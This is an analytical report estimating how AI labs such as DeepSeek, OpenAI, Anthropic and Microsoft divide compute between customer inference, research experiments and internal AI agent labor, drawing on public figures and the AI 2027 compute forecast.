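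DeepSeek measured its inference system for 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Inference used 278 nodes (2,224 chips) at its peak and 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips) on average. If the 278 nodes were the whole shared pool, an average of 51 nodes, or 18%, were free for other work. That equals 410 chips running all day, a fifth of the 2,048-chip cluster that trained V3 and R1, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*.

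The average doesn't show how much compute moved off inference at night. If inference used all 278 nodes for 16 hours and a constant smaller number for the other eight, that smaller number would have to be about 124 to give the reported average, leaving more than half of the nodes free overnight. These amounts are small by American standards. Anthropic's customers used an estimated 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 200 times DeepSeek's peak.

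The same account became famous for its profit margin. DeepSeek assumed that each chip rents for $2 an hour, which gives a cost of $87,072 for the day. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027:

theoretical profit ÷ cost = ($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 = 545%

That is a gross margin of 85%. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower because V3 cost much less to use than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night (Analytics Vidhya, *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, 2025). The cost figure covers only the chips that served customers, not research or salaries.

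DeepSeek's low serving cost is credible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s at nearly the speed DeepSeek had reported. The team estimated its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its standard chat model. DeepSeek would have covered the rent on its chips with only 15% of the theoretical revenue.

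### What makes the switching possible

DeepSeek can reuse its serving chips for research partly because it uses the same kind of chip for both. Inference also uses the same 8-bit and 16-bit number formats as training, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

DeepSeek's file system stores training data, data that speeds up inference, and *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Researchers can use a checkpoint to stop a job when customers return in the morning and resume it the next night. Small experiments and synthetic data generation probably suit the night hours best, since they can run on whatever chips are free. A large final run is harder to fit in because it normally needs a fixed set of chips for weeks or months.

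MiniMax uses a single software framework for training and inference and reassigns compute between tasks as needs change. Z.ai reports that scheduling methods developed for reinforcement learning can transfer directly to serving customers. This is plausible because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference.

Z.ai's newest chips may be harder to switch from serving customers to training models. The company now serves customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which needed a specially built inference engine because their memory is limited. If these chips are much worse at training, Z.ai could still use them to generate synthetic data or run internal AI labor, but moving them from customers to research would help its final training runs less.

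## How much compute internal AI labor uses

None of the labs publishes the share of its compute that goes to internal AI labor. OpenAI reports how heavily its researchers use coding agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, editing files and running programs. Based on those figures, internal AI labor probably used between 0.5% and 4% of OpenAI's compute in autumn 2026. The estimate may soon be out of date because use has been doubling roughly every month. It also excludes the experiments that agents launch, which can use far more compute than the agents themselves.

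### How heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a figure of $2,400 a day. Both figures use API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay for OpenAI's models. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's agents would cost an outside customer about $600,000 over a working year.

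The growth began well before August. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's output of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. That means it doubled about every five weeks. The same measure rose 27-fold in OpenAI's engineering department and 13-fold among its lawyers. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI finds a similar growth rate for researchers' use, valued at API prices.

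One reason for the growth is that agents have become better at the work. In October 2026 they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones, the average number of attempts per completed task fell from more than four to about two. Total use still rose because researchers gave agents so much more work.

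The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. They still need supervision on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

### From daily use to a share of compute

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of researchers by their daily use and the number of working days. With 2,000 researchers and 250 days:

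2,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $1.2 billion a year

If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, internal AI labor would use 2.4% of its compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026. The headcount is only an illustration, because OpenAI's September report doesn't give one. The report counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The share is proportional to the headcount, so it would be 1.2% with 1,000 researchers and 4.8% with 4,000.

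The estimate is too high because list prices include OpenAI's profit margin. In 2025 OpenAI's inference for paying users cost about 34 cents per dollar of revenue. If running agents also costs about a third of the list price, the $1.2 billion falls to $400 million, or 0.8% of the budget. The cost could be an even smaller fraction of the list price, since Anthropic's inference costs only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

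The median has the opposite effect because it hides the heaviest users. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, nearly 12 times the median. For the autumn, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a figure of $23,000 a day for top researchers. If that is again the 90th percentile, at least a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more and another 40% used at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be:

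0.10 × $23,000 + 0.40 × $2,400 = $3,260 a day

The real average is probably higher. When a few people use far more than the rest, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of daily use follows a bell curve, often fits reasonably well. A lognormal distribution with a median of $2,400 and a 90th percentile of $23,000 has an average of about $11,400, nearly five times the median. Much of that average comes from a small number of very heavy users, and OpenAI hasn't published their use, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

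| Average daily use per researcher | Yearly value at list prices | Share of $50 billion at list prices | Share if compute costs a third of list price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,400 (the median) | $1.2 billion | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| $3,260 (the lowest possible average) | $1.6 billion | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| $11,400 (lognormal) | $5.7 billion | 11.4% | 3.8% |

Agent running time provides a rough check. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is about 25 agent-hours per researcher per workday, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. With 2,000 researchers, about 2,000 agents would be running at any moment. If running time then grew as fast as spending, there would have been about 8,000 by the autumn.

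An agent probably needs less than one H100e on average, since a server processes many requests at once. Even if each agent used a whole H100e, 8,000 agents would use less than 0.5% of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the fleet has grown since.

The dollar figures imply many more chips per agent. A lognormal distribution fitted to the August figures averages about $3,800 a day, or $150 for each hour an agent ran. If a third of that paid for compute at $2 per H100e-hour, each running agent would have kept about 25 H100e busy, which is hard to believe even for large models that respond quickly. The lowest average that fits the August figures, $940 a day, still implies about six H100e per agent. Either the heaviest users are less extreme than in the lognormal fit, or list prices are more than three times the cost of the compute. The true share is therefore more likely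 near 1% than near 4%.

Including omitted use could raise the total. OpenAI says its metrics cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, but doesn't say what is missing. The missing use may include agents that no researcher supervises, such as automated systems that start jobs on a schedule. Counting only working days would also leave out agents that run through the weekend. If agents ran as much on weekends and holidays as on other days, the total would be 46% higher. Engineers outside the research organization add more, since *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, finds that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent.

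The estimates in the table depend more on the date than on any of these omissions, because they extend the autumn's daily use over a whole year. Estimates for calendar 2026 should be about a third as large, assuming that use doubled every month until October and then leveled off. If it kept doubling, the shares in the table could be several times too low by December.

If internal AI labor kept doubling every month from 1% of a fixed compute budget, it would use half of that budget in less than six months. Before then, OpenAI would have to slow the growth, run its agents on less compute, or take chips from experiments or customers.

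### The Navier–Stokes effort

A single project can use a lot of AI labor in a short time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. A lab could organize AI research in the same way.

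Those agents worked for up to 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour days. OpenAI used that agent time in less than four days. At the August rate, a research organization of 2,000 people would need about three and a half working weeks to use as much.

At one to six H100e per agent, the effort would have used 10,000 to 60,000 H100e. That is 0.6% to 3.4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so during those four days, work on one mathematics problem may have used more compute than all the researchers' ordinary agents. But at $2 per H100e-hour, the compute would have cost only $2 million to $11 million, at most about 0.02% of the 2026 budget. The true cost could be higher if the agents reasoned for longer, or made more parallel attempts, than ordinary coding agents do.

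The median can also miss very large projects like this one. If a single researcher had started all 10,000 agents, the median researcher's daily use wouldn't have changed. An annual average can hide large swings too, because a lab can give many more chips to AI workers for a few days and then return them to other work.

### AI workers and the experiments they launch

When an agent designs and starts an experiment, only the compute it uses to read, reason and write code counts as internal AI labor. The compute used to run the experiment counts as experiment compute, and the two amounts can be very different.

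Suppose an agent spends two hours preparing a test of a new training data mix, and the test trains a small model on 64 H100s for a day. If the agent uses six H100e at $2 an hour each, its work costs $24. The test uses 1,536 chip-hours and costs $3,072 at the same rate, or 128 times as much as the agent's work. The ratio would be much lower for an agent that spent all day fixing a bug and then ran a five-minute check.

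Agents probably affect OpenAI's compute use mainly by making more experiments possible. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex and a large increase in available compute, so the data don't show how much of the rise agents caused. Some of the additional experiments may have been small.

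Agents can save experiment compute as well as use it. OpenAI found that writing research and infrastructure code was its researchers' largest category of agent use in January. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs had also grown noticeably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. An agent that detects a failed run overnight can stop it before it wastes several more hours on hundreds of chips, which could save many times the compute the agent uses.

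More experiments need more chips, however, and researchers already seem to have more ideas than chips to test them on. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its newest models, called Astra, to more secure environments because the models might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while chips for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers had found other uses for most of the freed chips. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined total.

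OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease. If agents can already propose and code more experiments than a lab's chips can run, adding agents will mostly lengthen the queue of experiments, unless they choose better experiments or get the same information from smaller ones. During takeoff, a lab would therefore want more compute for experiments as well as more agents.

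### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published daily spending figures like OpenAI's, but it has let outsiders examine the relevant data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time positions and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed data on AI usage, headcount and training compute. The compute data included "training compute in each domain", according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

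The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't give the fraction of compute that goes to internal AI labor. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown whether compute was limiting research.

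METR's main conclusion, which it was able to publish, is an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

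*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the faster progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI assistance alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

These findings suggest that internal AI labor can matter a great deal even if it takes a small share of compute, though they don't establish how small Anthropic's share is. As a rough comparison, if 1,000 Anthropic researchers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's did in the autumn, their use would be worth $0.8 billion to $2.9 billion a year at list prices. At 15 cents per dollar of list price, the compute would cost $120 million to $430 million, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on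 compute in the third quarter of 2026. The headcount is an assumption, and Anthropic's researchers may use agents more heavily than OpenAI's.

There are no comparable public figures for Google DeepMind. In April 2026, Meta introduced an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranks teams by how many tokens they use, according to The Next Web. The totals aren't public, and the leaderboard may encourage employees to use tokens they don't need. Its name suggests that many of the tokens come from Anthropic's Claude. If so, some of Meta's internal AI labor runs on Anthropic's compute, where it counts as customer inference.

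## Times when companies moved compute between customers and research

Companies have usually moved chips already in use from research to customers. OpenAI did this in spring 2025, and SpaceX did it on a larger scale in 2026. Research has gained compute mainly when companies assigned it new chips that customers would have paid to use, as Microsoft and Google have both described. No public source records a company cutting a profitable service to free compute for research.

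### OpenAI's image launch in spring 2025

OpenAI borrowed compute from its researchers and delayed new features to meet demand for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. Pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became a craze. The tool brought in a million new users in under an hour, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company's chips were "melting" and temporarily limited how many images people could make, Fortune (2025) reported.

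In a company video, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the decision as "sacrificing the future for the present" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025) dates the video to December 17, 2025.

Neither executive said how many chips were moved or how long researchers went without them. The transfer was probably quick, since demand had jumped within hours. Even a modest transfer would have helped customers a lot, because at the end of 2024 research had an estimated 280,000 H100e and customers had about 100,000. Moving a tenth of the research chips would have given customers 28% more capacity. By the end of 2025, when the two uses were about equal, moving the same fraction would have added only 10%.

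### After GPT-5: new chips for customers

OpenAI seems to have met the next surge in demand mainly with new chips. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, traffic from developers doubled within 48 hours, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Altman then posted OpenAI's priorities for its scarce compute, which The Stack reproduces. Paying ChatGPT users came first, then developers' demand up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised them, then better service for free users, and finally new demand from developers.

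The list leaves out research, so it doesn't show whether researchers gave up any chips. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had room for about 30% more developer demand and would roughly double its fleet in five months. When a fleet grows that fast, the split can change a lot without either group losing chips. Suppose a lab divides its chips evenly between customers and research, then doubles its fleet and gives three-quarters of the new chips to customers. The customers' share rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though research has 50% more chips than before.

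Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. Altman told reporters that month that most of what the company was building was for inference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Customer inference also grew much faster than research compute over the year.

### SpaceX and Nvidia: selling compute that researchers could use

SpaceX moved a whole data center from a lab to an outside customer in May 2026, when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. In *AI*, Parekh cites a report that SpaceXAI achieved only 11% utilization there while training its Grok models, compared with 40% or more at other labs. Parekh concludes that SpaceX had capacity to spare.

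The chips may have been in use, but at 11% utilization, 276,000 H100e do only about as much work as 76,000 at 40%, so SpaceXAI probably gave up less research than the chip count suggests.

SpaceX could also get the chips back fairly soon. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's share filing that Willison quotes.

Nvidia faces the same choice, since it can't sell the chips it keeps for its own researchers. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits and more GPUs.

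By contrast, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI startups committed to more servers than they now need.

### Turning customers away

OpenAI has also dealt with shortages by limiting who can use a model. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company first released GPT-6 Astra to a handful of business customers in September 2026, to give itself time to add capacity. A week after the launch, with the model now open to paying users, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, though existing subscribers kept their access. It had similarly paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023.

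The pause in 2026 probably cost OpenAI little. Every 10,000 people turned away would have paid a total of $2 million a month, while OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $3 billion a month. Some of them might also have cost more to serve than they paid, because the $200 plan allows 20 times as much use as the $20 plan for ten times the price. OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems.

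Sottiaux also said that OpenAI was "pulling all the levers possible" to meet demand. That could include borrowing chips from research again, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

According to the newsletter Generative AI Art, Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had models more powerful than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to release them. This is weak evidence, because the source is secondhand and Altman was arguing at the time for spending trillions of dollars on data centers. If the claim is true, holding back these models let OpenAI avoid using a lot of compute to serve them without taking any from existing customers, while its own researchers could still use the models.

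### Sora: closing an unprofitable product

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. The closure freed compute that had served Sora's users, and much of it probably went to other customers. OpenAI told Engadget that it was closing the app "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the Sora research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). CNN reported that OpenAI also said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

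Brockman gave a similar reason in September in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its projects, and that it couldn't give entertainment priority over other work.

Estimates of Sora's running cost range from about $1 million a day, in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), to more than $15 million, in reports mentioned by BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora*. The lower figure is more believable. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of $250 million for the videos made in 2025 works out to roughly $2.7 million a day over the app's first three months. At $15 million a day, the app would have used 11% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

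Closing Sora would free about 21,000 H100e if Sora cost $1 million a day to run and each H100e cost $2 an hour. That is a little over 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so the savings would matter more to a small research team than to the company as a whole.

Reports differ on where the compute used for Sora went. Tech Newsday says it went to core models and business products, so some of it may have gone to training. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes Sora as unprofitable and links the decision to drop it to a possible share listing.

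The closure was also slow. OpenAI set April 26 as the last day for the Sora app and September 24, six months after the announcement, as the last day for developers' access. A lab that wanted compute urgently could act faster, but developers' products would suddenly stop working. Closing Sora also disrupted a partnership with Disney, which had licensed its characters for use in the app. VentureBeat relays a report that the deal was canceled.

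### Microsoft's forgone cloud revenue

Microsoft has given a rare public figure for the sales a company gives up by keeping chips for itself. Its cloud business, Azure, grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. According to Microsoft's transcript of its January 28, 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why Azure wasn't growing faster, given how much Microsoft was spending on equipment. Finance chief Amy Hood said growth would have been "over 40" percent if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure.

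Hood said new chips go first to Microsoft's own AI products, such as M365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Research and product development come next, including chips for the AI specialists Microsoft has been hiring, and Azure's customers get the remainder. Chief executive Satya Nadella added that "compute is also R&D" and that Microsoft doesn't want to maximize just one of its businesses.

Microsoft didn't say how many dollars this cost, but its results allow a rough estimate. Azure belongs to a division called Intelligent Cloud, which had revenue of $32.9 billion, up 29% from about $25.5 billion a year earlier. The division's server software business grew only 2%. If everything in the division except Azure grew 2%, Azure's share of the earlier revenue, *a*, follows from:

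39*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 29

This gives *a* = 0.73, or about $18.6 billion. Each percentage point of Azure growth was therefore worth about $190 million in the quarter.

| Azure growth if it had received all the new GPUs | Revenue forgone in the quarter | H100e that this would rent at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $0.19 billion | 42,000 |
| 42% | $0.56 billion | 126,000 |
| 45% | $1.12 billion | 253,000 |

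Hood's answer supports only the figure in the first row, as a minimum. Fortune (2026) paraphrased her as saying growth would have been well above 39%, which is stronger than what she said. The true figure was probably close to 40%, because Hood was trying to reassure investors and had a strong reason to name a higher number if she could.

At 40%, Microsoft gave up less than 1% of Azure's revenue that quarter. The loss would grow over time, since some of the chips had been running for only a few weeks. But the lost Azure revenue overstates what Microsoft gave up for research, because many of the chips went to Copilot products, which bring in their own revenue.

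In the same quarter, Microsoft also moved some capacity the other way, to Azure. Hood said efficiency gains had let the company do this and earn money from the capacity before the quarter ended.

Microsoft has much less freedom to reassign chips that it has already promised to customers. Hood said that many of the GPUs the company was buying were under contract for most of their useful life, and that contracts with some of the largest customers covered the GPUs' entire useful life. Microsoft therefore often decides who gets a chip before installing it.

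### Who decides, and how often

At OpenAI, executives divide research compute among teams through a budget. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company reassessed this budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, and senior managers decided whether to grant it. More recently, researchers have had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

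These decisions cause a lot of conflict. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations" are about allocating compute. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left after the company's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff. Tworek wanted to study models that keep learning from new data, but chief scientist Jakub Pachocki thought the existing approach was more promising.

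Tworek's dispute was part of a wider shift within OpenAI's research. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers in other areas often had requests refused or received too little compute to test their ideas. Chief research officer Mark Chen disputed this and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts could be true if Chen counts work on future language models as long-term research. Either way, customers can influence how a lab uses its research compute even when research's share of the total stays the same.

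A lab's public statements about its priorities are not very reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that and that managers routinely rejected its requests for compute beyond its budget. One of them said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or nearly all of it in the last year.

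Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, suggested in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that labs might run experiments at night, when fewer people use their products. A reader replied that labs don't shift compute so freely between research and inference, because each research team gets a fixed budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time.

The quarterly budgets at OpenAI support the reader's description of an ordinary week. But executives can override a budget when demand surges, as they did in the spring of 2025. Some companies also routinely move compute between customers and research, as DeepSeek does at night. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If research teams do keep their chips busy all the time, every hour that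 goes to customers delays an experiment.

### Limits on paying customers at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have come closest to putting research ahead of paying customers. Demand for Anthropic's Claude models began to exceed its serving capacity in late 2025, according to the newsletter longyield, and the company tightened its peak-hour limits in March 2026. Subscribers then used up their allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). The aim was to move demand to quieter hours.

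The limits gave competitors an opportunity, and OpenAI responded that it would double its own limits. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signaled that he would rather lose customers in the short term than buy too much compute.

Downing's account of the share filing suggests that research took about 70% of Anthropic's compute in the same half-year. Moving a seventh of that to customers would have given them a third more compute. Anthropic may have moved some, but not enough to avoid the limits, which suggests it valued the research more than the extra use. However, the limits applied to subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, so serving them more would have brought in little money right away.

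Anthropic then avoided having to choose between customers and research by buying more compute. It first made the SpaceX deal, which Amodei presented as a way to give customers more compute, and later signed expensive short-term contracts.

In June 2026, Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, and *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that some projects were delayed.

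Google probably lost sales as a result. Its policy of giving DeepMind's research first claim on compute may explain why it didn't use research chips to serve Meta, although nobody at Google has linked the two.

In both cases, the company limited growth in customer usage while research kept the compute it had. A lab can favor research this way while its fleet is growing quickly, because it can give researchers a larger share of the new chips without giving up existing revenue. It would have to cut existing service only if it wanted more research compute than the new chips could supply.

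## The AI 2027 forecast of a leading lab's split

In the most explicit published projection of a lab's split, research compute also grows mainly through new chips. The projection is part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that customers' share of OpenBrain's compute falls from about a third in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. The number of chips serving customers still rises more than twentyfold, because the whole fleet grows sixtyfold.

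Dean calls the split "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the 2027 figures depend on the scenario's very rapid progress. The 2024 column is an estimate for OpenAI. The later columns describe whichever lab leads, with OpenAI as the example.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
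| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Internal AI labor | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Customer inference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

"Late 2027" refers to the fourth quarter in the version of the scenario where OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals. "Monitoring" means using a cheaper model to check what the other models read and write.

### Where the shares come from

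The customer share for 2024 has the most evidence behind it. Sam Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean allows for growth over the year and for new reasoning models that write much more, and arrives at an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day, counting both input and output. At 10% utilization, that would keep about 75,000 H100s busy, or 30% of OpenAI's average fleet of 250,000. (The table has 33%, a small inconsistency in the original.)

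The other rows for 2024 have less evidence behind them. Synthetic data gets 50,000 chips, which Dean estimates is enough to produce about 35 trillion usable tokens. For internal AI labor, Dean assumes that 1,000 employees each have a model writing for them for about 16 minutes a day.

In 2027 OpenBrain stops large pretraining runs and keeps improving a big model it trained in 2026, so pretraining's share of training compute falls from 60% in 2024 to 5%. Dean expects training to need few additional chips after that, partly because copying the model to more sites would make it harder to keep secure. Most of the new chips can then go to experiments.

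The monitoring row is based on having a model that takes a tenth as much compute to run check half of all tokens, which requires a twentieth of the compute being monitored. At that rate, checking only customers and AI workers would take about 1% of the fleet in late 2027, so the 4% in the table makes sense only if OpenBrain also monitors its experiments and data generation.

### Why AI labor stops at 6%

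The share of compute for AI labor reaches 6% in early 2027 and stays there, even though AI research in the scenario speeds up that year from 4 times its normal pace to 2,000 times. Dean's reason is that running more AI workers would leave the lab with plenty of labor but too little compute for experiments.

A constant share still produces much more labor over time. In the first quarter of 2027, 6% of the fleet runs 300,000 copies of a model, each producing 230 tokens a second. By the fourth quarter the fleet has doubled and the models are a fifth of the size, so 6% runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, nearly quadrupling total output.

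Experiments would take about 5.25 million H100e in that last quarter, or roughly nine for each AI worker. If OpenBrain doubled AI labor's share of compute to 12% and took the extra chips from experiments, it would have twice as many workers proposing tests (1.2 million) and 17% less compute to run them on (4.35 million H100e). That would be fewer than four H100e per worker.

The argument is sound in direction, but the exact figure of 6% is a judgment. Ideally, a lab would add AI workers until one more chip was equally useful running an experiment or a worker, but nobody knows where that point lies. In the AI Futures Project's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better coding automation also matters less and less as experiment compute runs short. That model comes from the same group, so it adds little independent support. However, the post also mentions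 that a lab with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. The best share for AI labor could then be well above 6%.

If Dean is right, the share of compute going to AI workers would be a poor warning sign of takeoff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs report how they distribute their compute, because a shift toward internal inference, especially relative to external deployment, could suggest that AI is taking over research. In Dean's forecast, the ratio of AI labor to customer inference rises from 0.03 in 2024 to 0.14 in 2026 and 0.46 in late 2027, but during 2027 it rises only because the customers' share falls. The share for experiments grows from 14% to 35% over the same four quarters and would be a more direct sign.

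### Customers keep most of their chips

Multiplying the shares by the size of the fleet gives a different impression from the percentages alone.

| Average H100e | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole fleet | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Customer inference | 75,000–83,000 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 2.16 million | 1.95 million |
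| Research experiments | 10,000 | 50,000 | 240,000 | 3.36 million | 5.25 million |
| Internal AI labor | 2,500 | 30,000 | 160,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 |
| Training runs | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 2.64 million | 3 million |

Customer compute grows in every period until the last quarter, when it falls by about 200,000 H100e, or 10%. Rounding in the published shares and fleet sizes could explain much of the drop. Customers might not notice it, since the lab's models also need less and less compute to run.

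In the scenario, OpenBrain therefore gives other uses compute that would have gone to customers as it grew, and takes away little of what customers already had. If customers had kept their 28% share from 2026, they would have had 4.2 million H100e in late 2027. Their lower share leaves about 2.25 million of that for other uses, and only about a tenth of those 2.25 million had been serving customers one quarter earlier.

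OpenBrain also does little to turn customers away. Dean expects it to delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research. The public would keep using older models, though Dean suggests some companies might pay high prices for early access to the new ones. Revenue still triples that year, from $45 billion to $140 billion.

If the customers' share of the fleet falls from 28% to 13%, the fleet has to grow about 2.2-fold for them to keep the same number of chips. Dean forecasts that the leading lab's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, so this would take between seven and eight months. If the fleet didn't grow, the same change in shares would take away more than half of the customers' chips. A takeoff lasting only two or three months would be much closer to this no-growth case, so a lab would have to cut service to customers to reach Dean's late-2027 split.

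The assumed growth looks realistic so far. Dean expects the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and notes that 12 gigawatts would mean growing about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025. H100e should grow somewhat faster, since newer chips do more calculations per watt.

### What counts as a training run

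Dean's 40% for training runs is a share of all compute. It seems to clash with Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or about 7% of its total compute.

Both estimates can be roughly right because Epoch AI counts only the final runs of released models, while Dean's row covers OpenAI's reinforcement learning and its attempts to reach the next generation of pretraining, whether or not they led to a released model.

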